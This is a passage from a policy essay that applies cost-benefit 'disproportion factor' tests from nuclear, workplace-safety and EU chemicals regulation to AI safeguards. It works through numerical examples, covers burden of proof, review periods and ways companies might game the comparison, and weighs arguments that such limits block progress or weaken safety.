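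| C | 600 | $30,000 | 0 | $0 | $30,000 |

The company can then divide the usefulness loss from each move by the harm it avoids:

| Move | Usefulness loss | Harm avoided | Loss ÷ harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $3,500 | $6,000 | 0.58 |
| B to C | $8,500 | $2,000 | 4.25 |
| A straight to C | $12,000 | $8,000 | 1.5 |

Even a factor of 1 requires the move from A to B. A factor of 3 doesn't require the move from B to C, so the company can stop at B. Under a limit of no measurable loss, the company could keep A, because a seven-point drop is much larger than the noise in a test of 1,000 tasks. Under a limit of no substantial loss, whether it could keep A would depend on whether a court considered B's 8% loss substantial.

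The rule has to compare each option with the next safer one. Comparing A directly with C would give a ratio of 1.5, so a factor of 3 would wrongly seem to require C. That ratio is low because three-quarters of the harm avoided comes from the move to B, which gives up much less work. A company already at B would give up $4.25 of work for each further dollar of harm it avoided by moving to C.

Giving more weight to harm to outsiders could change the result. If the company loses $500 in each incident and its clients lose $1,500, the rule requires C when the clients' losses are multiplied by more than about 5.3.

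The gap between 4.25 and the permitted ratio of 3 is also small compared with the possible error in the estimates. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, some estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has already used the extreme value, exceeding the permitted ratio by less than a factor of three isn't a compelling reason to reject a precaution. If an incident actually cost $6,000, the ratio for moving from B to C would be about 1.4, which is below 3, so the company would have to choose C. The company would therefore need good evidence for its $2,000 estimate, such as records of what past incidents cost.

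### Adding a rare disaster

Now suppose that A and B, but not C, also have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster per 1,000 tasks. That adds $10,000 to the expected harm of each. The ratio for moving from A to B stays the same, but moving from B to C now avoids $12,000 of harm for the same $8,500 of lost work. The ratio for that move falls to 0.71, so even a factor of 1 requires C.

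This result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. With a factor of 1, the rule requires C if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 154,000, and with a factor of 3, that threshold falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. A company that wanted to keep B could claim that the chance was 1 in 2 million, and no practical test would prove it wrong.

A factor can also require surprisingly little spending to prevent a rare disaster. In an HSE example, a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values removing that risk for the plant's 25-year life at about £9,300, in 2003 prices. Even with a factor of 10, the company might not have to spend more than about £93,000.

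The chance of a disaster therefore needs a limit too, and that limit should cover all use of a product. If 10,000 companies each used B for 1,000 tasks a year and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%.

### Who has to prove the case

The developer should usually have to prove that a safer safeguard would reduce usefulness too much, because it can test different settings and outsiders can't. For permissions, the deployer often has more control and should have to justify its choice. EU chemicals law puts this burden on the applicant, and ClientEarth, an environmental law group, stresses that an applicant with too little evidence gets no authorisation while it tries again. HSE makes the owner of the chemical plant justify any factor below 10, and an AI rule might similarly start at 3 and make the developer justify anything lower.

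Small developers may find this burden heavy. ONR holds all operators to the same standard, regardless of what they can afford. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss the tests that EU law requires of AI developers and would take a developer's size into account. A rule could combine both approaches by letting small developers begin with cheap tests while holding them to the same limit on harm. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with simple tests for everyone, because a model that clearly fails an easy version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real one.

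They also explain that under EU law, if two measures are equally effective, a regulator can demand only the less burdensome one. By the same principle, a developer that could reduce a risk equally well with a filter or with vetted access should be free to choose whichever leaves the system more useful to its users.

### Whose losses count

HSE counts a precaution's costs to the company that takes it, but not its costs to members of the public. A rule for AI should count losses to users, because they bear much of the lost usefulness. When Fable 5's filter blocked biology questions, for example, biologists lost help with their research, while Anthropic may have lost very little.

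The developer shouldn't be the one to value the lost benefits. *Benefit-Cost Analysis in EU Chemicals Legislation* (Georgiou, Rheinberger and Vainio, 2018) looks at more than 100 applications to keep using hazardous chemicals and finds that many applicants had trouble explaining why the effects they expected on themselves and other companies mattered to society. If a customer moves from one AI company to another, the first company loses a sale, but the customer still gets the work done.

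The developer could instead report how many tasks each configuration completes, while users report what those tasks are worth and what they would do without the system. A regulator could then check both sets of figures and assign a value to the harm itself, because neither the developer nor its users have much reason to give a high estimate.

### Exceptions for high-value uses

The same loss can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Suppose a hospital also uses B, with the same risks, for tasks worth $500 each. Moving to C would cost the hospital $85,000 per 1,000 tasks and avoid $12,000 of expected harm, a ratio of about 7. Under a factor of 3, the hospital could keep B, but the company with $50 tasks would have to move to C. The rule should therefore set limits by use rather than by model.

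This kind of exception shouldn't override a ceiling. If B's risk were above the ceiling, the hospital would need a less risky way to use it, such as limiting access to a few vetted staff.

The regulator would need evidence that the restrictions work. Anterola and colleagues say an auditor should check, among other things, how often vetting admits the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse and how easily someone could take over an account. They point out that nobody can yet enforce a common minimum for all developers. California's SB-53, for instance, penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

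Each exception should specify the use and users it covers and its end date. A rule could also bar exceptions for uses that fail an essential use test.

### Time to comply

The time allowed should depend on what a delay costs. B's net benefit is $2,500 higher than A's per 1,000 tasks. If the company runs 1,000 tasks a month, staying with A for six months costs $15,000. The delay is worth allowing if switching immediately would add $20,000 in disruption costs, but not if it would add only $5,000.

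A company can often reduce the risk until B is ready, for example by having staff approve the agent's riskiest actions. ONR notes that an operator can sometimes put in a simple measure quickly while it works on a more complete one.

A known deadline may be enough to make some companies switch. *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), from the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, reports that nobody had applied to keep using 15 of the 43 hazardous substances whose application deadlines had passed.

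### Review dates

A limit that fits today's systems can become too lenient as safer ones improve. Suppose a developer improves C until it completes 740 tasks, still with no incidents. Even without the billion-dollar disaster, moving from B to C would then lose $1,500 of work and avoid $2,000 of harm. The ratio of lost work to avoided harm would be 0.75, so even a factor of 1 would require the move, which a factor of 3 didn't require before C improved.

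EU permissions for hazardous chemicals expire partly for this reason. When the first 24 came up for review, the amount companies asked to use had fallen from 19,000 tonnes a year to about 600. ECHA takes this as a sign that companies had found substitutes, although some may have closed or moved production abroad. Its committees also recommended review periods averaging 2.7 years shorter than applicants had proposed.

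Reviews would have to be much more frequent for AI. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter 59 days after launch, so a permission lasting several years would soon be based on obsolete evidence. A permission for AI might instead last six months, or less if a much better safeguard appeared.

A review should repeat the comparison instead of automatically tightening the limit. Fingleton criticises the 2006 lowering of radiation dose targets in Britain's nuclear safety guidance, which was made because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the danger had hardly changed. If new evidence shows that an AI system causes less harm than people feared, the review should be able to relax the requirement.

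### How companies can game the comparison

The simplest way to evade the rule is to leave out the best alternative. If the company tested only A and C, the ratio would be 1.5. With a factor of 1, it could keep A, although the rule would have required B if anyone had tested it. ONR expects operators to record every option they considered, including partial measures and combinations, and tells inspectors to look for a process that starts with the safest option. An AI regulator could ask for the same.

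A company can also add an option designed to be rejected. Suppose it lists a version that completes 800 tasks with 3.9 incidents. Moving from A to this version would cost $2,000 to avoid $200 of harm, a ratio of 10. If the rule let the company stop at the first step that was too expensive, it would never have to consider B. An evaluator can prevent this by first removing any option that performs worse than a mixture of two others. Splitting the work between A and B would complete the same 800 tasks with only about 2.3 incidents, so the evaluator would remove the decoy.

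Companies with safer products have a strong reason to expose a weak alternative, so the regulator should let them set up their own systems for the test. ChemSec and ClientEarth complain in *How to find and analyse alternatives in the authorisation process* that applicants don't always provide accurate and full information about alternatives. They add that approving a chemical when a suitable alternative exists "rewards the laggards and frustrates the frontrunners".

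Inflated estimates of benefits seem to be common. According to ChemSec's *Lost at SEA*, the EU's chemicals agency reviewed its first 100 opinions on applications and found that applicants had overestimated the benefits to society in 75% of cases, mainly by exaggerating the jobs and profits at stake. ChemSec campaigns for stricter rules on chemicals, but the figure comes from the agency's own review.

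An evaluator can work out how much exaggeration it would take to change the answer. With a factor of 3, the rule requires the move from B to C if a task is worth less than about $35, so the company would need solid evidence that a task is worth $50. The company should also subtract the value of substitutes. If users could do 100 of the 170 lost tasks another way, at a net value of $40 each, the loss would be $4,500 and the ratio would be 2.25, which is below 3, so the rule would require C. Prices, sales forecasts and customer surveys can help check these figures.

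A company can also overstate the cost of a safeguard. HSE doesn't let a company count the cost of a deluxe measure when a basic one would be enough, and it makes the company subtract any savings. ONR counts only the plant downtime that wouldn't have happened anyway. A developer likewise shouldn't count the full cost of retraining a model that it was about to retrain for other reasons.

Another trick is to define the task around one product, as the narrow wording of the billing job did. To catch this, an evaluator can ask users to describe the job before they see the options, and compare the company's description with its advertising. If the company sells its agent as a way to get invoices paid sooner, an agent that asks for approval may do that job almost as well.

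A company's own incident figures can also improve because its users have moved to riskier tools. Suppose staff take 100 of the tasks that C can't do to an unapproved agent that causes one incident in every 50 tasks. C still has no incidents, but the unapproved agent causes two, compared with one under B. A regulator could ask staff what they do after a refusal, and could also introduce C in a few offices first and count incidents with every tool. It should ask a company that opposes the requirement for similar evidence, because the company has a reason to exaggerate how many users would leave.

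### Do such limits block progress?

Fingleton argues in detail that safety rules can block progress. He describes Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames much of this on regulation. One British target for radiation doses to people near a nuclear site is less than a hundredth of the dose an average person receives each year. EDF, which is building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, has spent £700 million on protecting fish there. Its modelling suggests that this would save about one salmon every 12 years and at most about 550 other fish a year.

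The fish example is a good argument for limiting the sacrifice. Fingleton describes habitat rules under which developers have to deal with any risk they identify, however small. A disproportion factor would have given them a point at which they could stop. AI developers need one too because, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino note, they can always add one more measure to reduce an AI system's risks.

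Fingleton's criticism is stronger against high factors and low ceilings. He wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality that considers, among other things, whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. This is a reasonable question for AI, since a safeguard might stop a whole line of research. But developers could call almost any use desirable, so they should have to show which activity would stop, who would lose it and why no substitute would do.

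He also reports disagreement about whether gross disproportion is still the legal test, because Lord Mance, in a Supreme Court judgment, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A rule for AI could avoid this uncertainty by stating its factor from the start.

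### Does any allowance for usefulness gut safety?

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warn about pressure in the other direction. They expect that politicised nuclear regulation, which governments justify partly by a supposed AI arms race, will skew cost-benefit analysis and may lead regulators to accept more radiation risk. Similar pressure could loosen AI rules, because people can easily lower a guess about the chance of a disaster.

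This is a convincing reason not to rely on weighing costs against benefits when the harm could be catastrophic. Neither HSE nor ONR lets a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. An AI rule could do the same by setting its ceiling before anyone has a particular product to defend.

For lesser harms, refusing any allowance for lost usefulness would probably do more harm than good. In the example without the disaster, it would force the company to use C and give up $8,500 of work to avoid $2,000 of harm, and some of that harm might return as staff turned to riskier tools. EU chemicals law allows for usefulness, yet the amount of chemicals that companies asked to use still fell by 97% in the first 24 reviews. Those companies knew their permissions would expire and they would have to prove their case again. A permanent exemption would have given them much less reason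 to look for a substitute.
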